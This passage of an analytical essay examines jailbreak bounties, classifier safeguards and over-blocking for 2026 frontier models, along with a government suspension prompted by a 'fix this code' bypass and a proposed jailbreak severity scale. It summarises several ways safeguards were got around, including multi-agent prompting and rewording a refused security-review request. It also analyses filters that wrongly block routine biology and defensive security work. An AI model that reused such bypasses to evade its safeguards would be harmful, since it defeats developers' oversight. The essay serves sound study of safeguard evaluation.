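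In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for computer security. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak more broadly than the earlier bounties did, as any prompt, script or software harness that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Participants in an external bounty found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours. Outside organisations also found none for long agentic tasks, although the UK institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

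SC Media reports from the model's system card that bounty participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, which worked only for particular tasks. Anthropic's own automated attackers had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

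Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. There was still no known universal jailbreak on 30 June, when Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return after a suspension over a narrower jailbreak. By then, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the original safeguards and a revised version. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also opened an ongoing HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model.

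The calculation that put an upper limit on FAR.AI's zeros also works for hours of testing. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate $r$ per hour, the 95% limit after $T$ hours without a success is

$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

so a test of 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours. The last column of the table gives this one-sided 95% limit for four tests. For the public challenge, which had one success, the numerator is about 4.7 instead of 3.

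| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,600 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Final classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

By this measure, one success in 3,700 hours is stronger evidence for the defender than none in 1,000. The tests covered different subjects and defined success differently, so the table cannot be used to rank the systems. The table also counts everyone's hours equally, which is clearly wrong. The experts who broke GPT-5.5 in six hours would probably find more in a day than most bounty participants would in a month. More hours from the same kind of participant would tighten the limits in the table but would not show what such experts could do.

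### What the prizes buy

Money affects who takes part and how long they persist. The first bounty paid $95,000 in total, including small payments for the survey, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour, all of it to the four winning entries. A participant who thinks 100 hours of work would give them a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect to earn $12.50 an hour. Many skilled people will take part anyway, out of curiosity or for their reputation, but a criminal group or a government could pay much more.

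OpenAI has run similar programmes for biology, with a narrower definition of success. For ChatGPT agent, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes and added that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. Under these rules, an attack that needs a small change for each question is not a universal jailbreak. It might count as one under Anthropic's rules, which require a common strategy, so a report of no universal jailbreaks would be weaker evidence of robustness from OpenAI's programme than from Anthropic's.

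In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and limited it to the Codex desktop application. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The higher prize might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that OpenAI wants more people to look. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcements do not give the number of participants, hours or successes. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate even the rough limits in the table above.

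Companies have good reason to keep successful jailbreak prompts secret, because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the company fixes it. But they could still publish counts, hours and grading rules, as Anthropic has for its classifiers.

### Skill, time and money as the threat set

The output-side specification required the chance of a forbidden reply to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every input $x$. A bounty tests something narrower. Let $R(s, t, b)$ be the set of inputs that attackers with skill $s$, time $t$ and budget $b$ would try. The test is then whether

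$$\Pr\big[\text{reply} \in H \mid x\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in R(s, t, b)$$

and since nobody can collect all of $R$, the bounty only samples from it. In this expression, $R$ does the job that the set of permitted edits did for images.

A defender of output rules can object that this confuses the requirement with the evidence that it has been met. A bridge must carry every lorry within its weight limit, although engineers test it with only a few. The requirement on an assistant could likewise cover every input, even if people can attack it with only some. This is a good objection, and it explains what the written rule contributes. Participants in the public challenge invented their own attacks, and the organisers could judge the results only because they had already decided which replies were harmful.

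The tests support a claim only about attackers broadly like those who took part. Tests on a bridge support broader conclusions because engineers understand how weight strains steel, so they can infer how the bridge will behave under other lorries. Nobody has a comparable theory of how classifiers respond to text, and the experience with the cascade shows how badly conclusions drawn from one group of attackers can fail for another.

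Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks has separate scores for how much effort and skill an attack takes once someone knows the technique, and for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that requires months of specialist work scores zero on the second measure, and one that is already public gets the full score.

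So attacker skill, time and budget now define the threat set for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, even though the written rule still applies to every input. This threat set is less stable than a limit on how far an attacker may change an image, because publishing a jailbreak makes it available to people with almost no skill or money. A universal jailbreak that took its inventor 100 hours to find takes a reader a few minutes to copy. A bounty estimates the skill, time and money needed to find a jailbreak, but what later attackers need depends on whether the inventor keeps it secret and how quickly the company responds.

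Developers also influence the set by choosing who may test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos models go to selected users with some safeguards removed, so the missed tests might have concerned the model's abilities more than its resistance to jailbreaks. But if a company did the same with a model released to the general public, its results could exclude some of the attackers most likely to succeed.

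## Where the line falls in dual-use work, and what caution costs

Red-teamers can report a success only if somebody has already decided which replies are forbidden. That decision is fairly easy for nerve gas but much harder for dual-use work, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a vaccine laboratory grows the pathogen it hopes to protect people from, and a bank hires people to break into its own network. Critics of output rules doubt that anyone can determine which replies about such work belong in the forbidden set $H$.

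A filter may block harmless work because it misclassifies the text. It may also classify the text correctly and still have no way to tell whether to block it, because an attacker would have sent the same words. Suppose a juror for a crime-fiction prize needs to check who the murderer is and asks the bookseller's assistant, which blocks spoilers. A better classifier could stop confusing questions about the cook's recipes with questions about the cook's guilt, but no classifier could distinguish the juror's "Who did it?" from the same question sent by anyone else.

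### Writing down what is harmless

Adding a list of harmless content made the chemical-weapons classifiers much more robust because such a list reduces misreadings. Sharma and colleagues trained the versions with and without the list on the same pool of ordinary harmless conversations. The list apparently helped because its examples show where the line falls between harmless and harmful content, which ordinary conversations mostly do not.

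The team set the thresholds so that the system would block at most 5% of single questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and at most half a percentage point more of the longer conversations than Claude refused on its own. A classifier that blocked fewer harmless exchanges about soap-making could block more borderline replies within these limits.

The team also removed parts of the harmless list one at a time: innocent chemistry, innocent subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Classifiers also performed worse when built from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests than from one trained only to predict text. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the refusal-trained model applies the standard of harm it learned earlier, for instance by treating any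 discussion of explosives as dangerous.

In preliminary tests, they found they could reduce false positives simply by identifying what a classifier wrongly blocked, adding those subjects to the harmless list and retraining. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out benign uses in detail, consulted experts and trained a new version. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered the new version about 85% less often.

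Most of the benefit goes to people asking about symptoms, test results or coursework, and to clinicians. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A longer harmless list could not help researchers in these fields, because Anthropic blocks their work on purpose.

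### Refusal rates and the traffic behind them

Anthropic's published rates fell from about 44% for the 2024 prototype to 0.05% at the start of 2026, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| System | Subjects | Traffic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First red-teamed prototype | CBRN weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% false positives |
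| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Chemical weapons | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, from free and Pro users | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Final system in Cunningham and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries in December 2025 | 0.05% flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Computer security, biology, chemistry and copying of the model | User sessions | Safeguards triggered in under 5% |

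The 0.38-point increase is 19 conversations out of 5,000, so sampling error alone could put the true increase anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it. Cunningham and colleagues call it a large improvement on 0.38%, but they counted queries and the earlier team counted conversations. If each conversation contained ten queries and flags fell on them independently, 0.05% of queries would mean about 0.5% of conversations. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that share, but the two figures do not establish a nearly eightfold improvement.

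The comparisons within the newer paper are more reliable, though the systems guarded different Claude models. In that paper, the final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade, which refused 0.036%. The probe let the filter run with much less compute, but it did not reduce the number of refusals.

The rate Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch is even harder to compare. A session with a coding agent can contain many exchanges, and at 0.05% per exchange, about 100 exchanges would give a 5% chance of at least one flag. Anthropic had also widened the filters to cover more subjects and deliberately made them stricter.

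### What an average hides from a chemist

Block rates on ordinary traffic are low partly because most people never ask about chemistry. If specialists send 1% of all queries and receive all the blocks, an average block rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for them. A specialist who asks 20 chemistry questions a day would then have a 64% chance of being blocked at least once that day.

Sharma and colleagues measured this effect. The classifiers that added 0.38 points on ordinary traffic blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of the harder ones in GPQA. A chemist whose questions resembled GPQA's would have about a 22% chance of asking five without a block. Because benchmark questions differ from what working chemists type, the team also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of these on its own, and the classifiers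 blocked another 3.4%, about nine times their effect on ordinary traffic.

Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifiers lacked the expertise to follow difficult chemistry, and that better models will reduce the problem. That is reasonable for exam questions, which have little to do with weapons, but it applies much less to a toxicologist whose real work overlaps with a forbidden category.

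For computer security, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine tasks, so a weaker model will often answer instead. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap may be noise, and a benchmark with more security tasks would presumably show a larger one.

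### Four categories for computer security

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. It then published the boundaries its security classifiers are meant to apply, which sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to assess its security | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
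| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Responding to a break-in | Allow |

Even the prohibited category contains techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits them because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. Some prohibited tasks also closely resemble benign ones. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign.

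For high-risk work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful requests is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A reply usually contains neither fact. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not have found it, and low-risk otherwise. The same reply can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a new model. For this kind of work, $H$ is not a fixed set of replies, because membership depends on the user and the date.

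Anthropic handles part of this uncertainty with a safety margin, setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the dispute, it trained another classifier, which flagged still more harmless coding and debugging.

The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose a probably harmless request scores 0.4, a dangerous one scores 0.7, and a jailbreak lowers the scores to 0.1 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 now lets both requests through, but a threshold of 0.2 lets through only the probably harmless one. This works if the jailbreak lowers scores modestly. A jailbreak that made a dangerous request look entirely innocent would get past any threshold that left the model usable.

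At launch, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Companies that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves.

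The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write can trigger a block. This could be especially inconvenient for someone investigating a computer break-in, whose files may contain many of the attacker's commands. On its help page, Anthropic suggests that blocked users edit the message and try again. This is sensible advice for honest users, but attackers also reword blocked messages, so repeated rewording is ambiguous evidence of misuse.

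### The rules by late 2026

Anthropic moved the line in September 2026, when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs still go to an Opus model. The company expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions from the security filters. It describes this drop as a reduction in false positives, but attributes part of it to the new permission. That part comes from the change to $H$ and doesn't require the classifier to have become more accurate.

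Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a public model and a restricted one. Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards for security and biology. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those safeguards, and that only authorised organisations can use it.

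Less capable models have looser rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because it is worse than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has filters like Fable 5's and passes dual-use requests to Opus 5. A virologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore still get Opus 5's answers to the questions they upgraded for.

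Honest users can also pay for requests blocked by mistake. If a biology filter stops a request before Fable 5 or 5.1 writes anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for security requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says it charges in the categories where false positives were lowest as of September, which implies that they were higher in security.

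Competitors filter differently. OpenAI first checks whether the topic is biology. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's outer filters were much stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. A security researcher and a biologist could therefore reasonably disagree about which company's model is more restrictive.

### The cost to defence and science

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 when it came out. He told CSO that it rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign, so much of this rerouting was presumably a false positive by Anthropic's standard. CSO suggests that the classifiers may have been recognising security as a subject without separating attack from defence. Lee's tests were early and informal, and they came before both the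 stricter June classifier and the looser September rules.

The objection is that slowing defenders down can itself lead to harm, because they have to protect every part of a system while an attacker needs only one way in. An attacker blocked by a filter can look for a jailbreak, but a hospital's security team will usually follow the rules and accept the weaker model. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, citing the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

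Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses this example to show how hard it is to separate medicine from poison. A filter that sends such work to a weaker model may delay a treatment, and nobody will be able to trace the delay to the blocked question that caused it.

Anthropic replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that a broad filter let everyone else use Fable 5 immediately. Refining the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company also expected to narrow the filters later, and did so in both biology and security within three months.

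A simple calculation shows where this reply is strongest. Let $p$ be the chance that the person asking intends harm, $h$ the expected extra harm if the strong model answers an attacker, and $b$ what an honest user loses if only the weaker model answers. Blocking is worthwhile when $p\,h > (1-p)\,b$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{b}{h}$$

If $b$ is $10 and $h$ is $10 million, the developer should block a request when at least about one in a million people who send it is malicious. Falling back to a decent model instead of refusing outright lowers $b$, which justifies more caution. If an outright refusal would cost the user $100, the developer should block only when at least one person in 100,000 is malicious.

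For someone asking Fable 5 about a blood test, $b$ is small, and a few weeks of overblocking seems reasonable to avoid even a slight chance of helping with a biological weapon. In security, $b$ can include a break-in that a defender would have prevented, so the same caution is harder to justify. When other models can already do the task, both $h$ and $b$ are small, because attackers and defenders can use those models instead. Blocking such requests achieves little except as a safety margin around more dangerous ones.

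The calculation also helps explain why the biology filter grew. The 2025 classifiers were meant to stop novices, so in principle they could let graduate-level chemistry through without much risk. For Fable 5, Anthropic also worries about skilled actors, including state weapons programmes, because the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. A model that can speed up an expert attacker does so by helping with the same expert work that legitimate biologists want help with. As models improve, both $h$ and $b$ rise for more of this work.

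### Judging the user as well as the text

If attackers and defenders send the same words, a developer can try to find out who is asking. Bayes' rule shows why this helps:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{defender}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{defender})} \times \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}$$

The first factor on the right is what a classifier can learn from the text. It is large for a request to make ransomware, because few defenders send one. It may be close to 1 for a penetration test, so even a perfect reader would learn almost nothing about the user's purpose. Vetting changes the other factor. Suppose $b$ is $50 and $h$ is $1 million, so that blocking is worthwhile when the odds that the user is an attacker exceed 1 in 20,000. If one attacker sends the request for every 10,000 defenders among the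 general public, the developer should block it. If vetting reduces the odds to one in a million, the developer should allow the same request from vetted users.

Anthropic has used this approach since before Fable existed. About 200 organisations already had access to a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By late 2026, organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also has trusted-access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on verified security professionals and life-science institutions.

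In the life-sciences programme, Mythos 5.1 has safeguards suited to professional research, but the safeguards for other subjects stay in place. A stolen biology account should therefore be of little extra use for hacking. Anthropic also uses a milder form of vetting for its Opus models, whose classifiers consider signals of how trustworthy an account is. That may help established customers without their having to apply, though it could disadvantage new customers.

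Vetting users handles true dual use better than any refinement of the text classifier, because it provides evidence that isn't in the text. It lets the developer give the strong model to a biologist or penetration tester without giving it to everyone who can imitate one. The developer can also keep a wide safety margin for the public while hindering science and defence less.

An access programme helps only the people it admits. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. The life-sciences programme verifies organisations, which excludes independent researchers. The security programme did not cover Opus 5.5 in November. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need a vulnerability scan as much as a bank does, but has no compliance department to handle the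 application.

Admitting more people also gives the wrong person more ways to gain access. If each of 200 organisations had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder into its account, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be 87%. Monitoring could limit what the intruder obtained, but the developer would again need to recognise misuse from behaviour, this time among users whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

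Checking identity also answers only part of the question Anthropic asks about high-risk work. A verified penetration tester may have permission to attack a client's network but not another company's. To tell whether an attack is authorised, the developer would need to know who owns the network and what the owner agreed to, and the tester could lie about both.

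## Whether a breach is judged by the rule or by its consequences

Suppose a newspaper review gives away the ending of the bookseller's novel, and a week later a reader tricks the assistant into naming the cook. The assistant has broken its rule, but the reader has learned only what the newspaper had already printed. Someone testing the filter would record a failure that someone counting spoiled endings would leave out.

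The organisers of a bug bounty use a rubric to decide in advance whether to judge a breach by the rule it breaks or by its consequences. Nobody had agreed on such a standard for Claude Fable 5 by June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a bypass was serious enough to justify ending users' access to the model.

### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart for selected partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would block Fable 5 from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. By that description, almost any security work from Fable 5 would be a breach. The public knew the rule only in outline until July, when Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should block and allow.

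Soon after Fable 5's release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass that used several AI agents to prompt the model. Pliny reported useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 (they may have come from Opus 4.8, its fallback model) and that the others contained general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model past its own refusals, but the classifiers run separately, and Anthropic found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got dangerous content past them.

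Anthropic used a demanding definition, under which a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A bypass that obtains only harmless content does not qualify, even if the safeguards should have blocked it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) used the ordinary definition and treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already bypassed.

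Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a different technique. Their report reached the Trump administration, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone, according to Fortune (2026). On Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

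On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and appears to have been the only outside expert to see the report. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* contains her account of it.

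The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, since defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), she called it "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her.

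Anthropic's own account, published on June 30, sounds less innocent because it says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Both accounts may describe the same script, since a test of a repair often has to trigger the flaw. But they suggest different categories for it. Anthropic's four categories of security work include debugging, which is benign, finding flaws that other models can find, which is low-risk, and developing exploits, which is high-risk.

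One short request therefore led to work in three of the four categories. A model must find an unidentified flaw before repairing it, and may have to write something close to an exploit to test the repair. For an input classifier given only "fix this code", allowing the request would have been correct. Anthropic's claim that the technique reached only the safety margin fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit demonstration.

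### The officials' case

Officials said little in public about their reasons. Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable's guardrails. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes the breach in terms of the rule, saying that the technique let Fable search for vulnerabilities when its safeguards should have prevented this.

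The officials had a stronger case for acting on this than they made in their few statements. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only safeguards separated the public from a system that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A plain request got past those safeguards within three days. Officials could reasonably worry about what else that request would unlock, since no one had yet measured it.

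Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

These tests are good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but much weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws were public or planted, so finding them did not require Fable's full ability. To learn whether "fix this code" gave attackers access to that ability, someone would have to try it on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique capability, but the tests it describes cover only the findings in the report.

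A harmless bypass might still warn of harmful ones, but the strength of that warning depends on the size of the safety margin. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new filter is weak throughout. They put the chance that someone finds a harmless bypass within three days at 90% if the filter is weak and 60% if it is strong. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the chance that the filter is weak from 20% to only 27%. If a strong filter had only a 10% chance of such a bypass, the same discovery would raise it to 69%.

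The numbers are invented, but Fable 5 was probably closer to the first case. Its safety margin was so wide that some of the harmless requests inside it were bound to get through. A government that treats every bypass alike would penalise that caution. A developer could avoid the penalty by blocking less, since a request that the rule allows cannot produce a breach.

The fear of a bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose users already had looser safeguards. According to Bove, the government approved Mythos first, for over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Approving it first makes more sense if officials were also worried about who could use the underlying capability.

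### What the repair cost

Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about at least the second point. The new classifier blocked the reported technique almost every time, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. If the company was right that the technique gave attackers nothing, blocking it had little direct security benefit. Blocking it may have helped indirectly by widening the safety margin around more dangerous requests, and it helped get the model back online.

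Three months later, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would then have been within the rule, though the exploit demonstration might still have broken it.

Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the controls. Moussouris notes that the colleagues who signed the open letter with her had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are evidence that security professionals thought the controls harmful, but not independent evidence about what the technique could do. Her own objection draws on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She later helped negotiate exemptions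 for defensive work.

Anthropic's broader objection was that if one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. *Resilient Cyber's Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks? (2026)* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The proof doesn't show how easily people will find the prompts that work, but it supports Anthropic's narrower point that a government needs some way to rank breaches if it wants to allow any releases.

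### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic proposed a ranking of jailbreaks by severity when it brought Fable 5 back, and published a fuller draft within days. The company was developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

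An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds the results.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output matches or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
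| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or stays confidential | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A technique that produces many wrong answers scores lower on capability gain if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

Adding scores is reasonable if each point represents a multiplication of risk. Let $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ be the four scores, and suppose each point multiplies the expected harm by $k$. Then

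$$k^g \times k^b \times k^w \times k^d = k^{\,g+b+w+d}$$

so the total tracks the product of the four factors. This is one interpretation of the draft, which describes the scale only as logarithmic in spirit. It also shows why capability gain needs special treatment. A public technique that worked everywhere on the first try could earn a high total even if it gave attackers nothing. Under the draft, a zero for capability gain therefore ends the scoring, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

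If Anthropic's tests were right and complete, Amazon's technique would be graded as merely informational, even though it led to the withdrawal of two models. The technique was easy to find and news headlines soon made it public, but neither fact would affect the grade.

For other jailbreaks, assessors may raise the calculated level if the total understates the danger, but may not lower it. They might raise it for a narrow technique that exposes one critical flaw in widely used software, for a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon, or for one that becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The first case matters because a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even though exploiting that vulnerability can do enormous damage.

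### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software used by a vast number of Java programs. It became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If somebody jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and scanners already detect it.

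The table adds invented numbers and an intermediate stage to the example. Gain is the jailbroken model's chance of finding the flaw minus the best other tool's chance, or zero if the other tool does at least as well.

| Time of assessment | Jailbroken model | Best other tool | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 90% | 0% | 90 |
| After another model partly catches up | 90% | 60% | 30 |
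| Today | 90% | 100% | 0 |

The figures in the first column never change. Under a rule against finding vulnerabilities, the three breaches would count as identical, while the severity scale would rate the first far above the last. The scale is plainly better for deciding how urgently to respond. For example, an engineer who worked all weekend to stop a model from finding Log4Shell today would protect nobody, because the vulnerability is already public.

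The ban on lowering a score stops an assessor from overruling the calculation on a particular date. It does not prevent this decline, because a later assessment starts from the tools available at that time and may produce a lower floor.

### When the baseline is another jailbroken model

The moving baseline can hide a capability gain when several models have the same weakness. Suppose two companies' models can find a dangerous class of flaws that no other tool can, and the same jailbreak bypasses both models' safeguards. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, both can report a capability gain of zero. Attackers have still gained an ability they would lose if both companies fixed the problem.

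The zero may be correct for a decision about one product, because withdrawing one model would leave the attacker with the other. But it is badly wrong for a regulator who can act on the whole industry and needs to compare the present situation with one in which every affected model is fixed. Anthropic stressed in its June statement that other models could find the reported flaws without any bypass, which avoids the problem in that case. The draft scale would be safer if it counted another model in the baseline only when that model needs no bypass.

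0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring system, treats shared weaknesses in nearly the opposite way, rating a technique as more severe when it breaks more models from more companies. This is reasonable for judging how far a technique could spread, but it can give a high score to one that obtains nothing useful. The two systems would rank the same shared technique very differently, depending on the baseline the assessor chose for capability gain.

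Developers can also change the baseline by releasing models. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own. Once a company releases a model that performs some task freely, a jailbreak that gets a stronger model to do the same task will score little or nothing. That score is fair if the release was safe, but it understates the jailbreak's harm if the release was a mistake.

### The developer as judge

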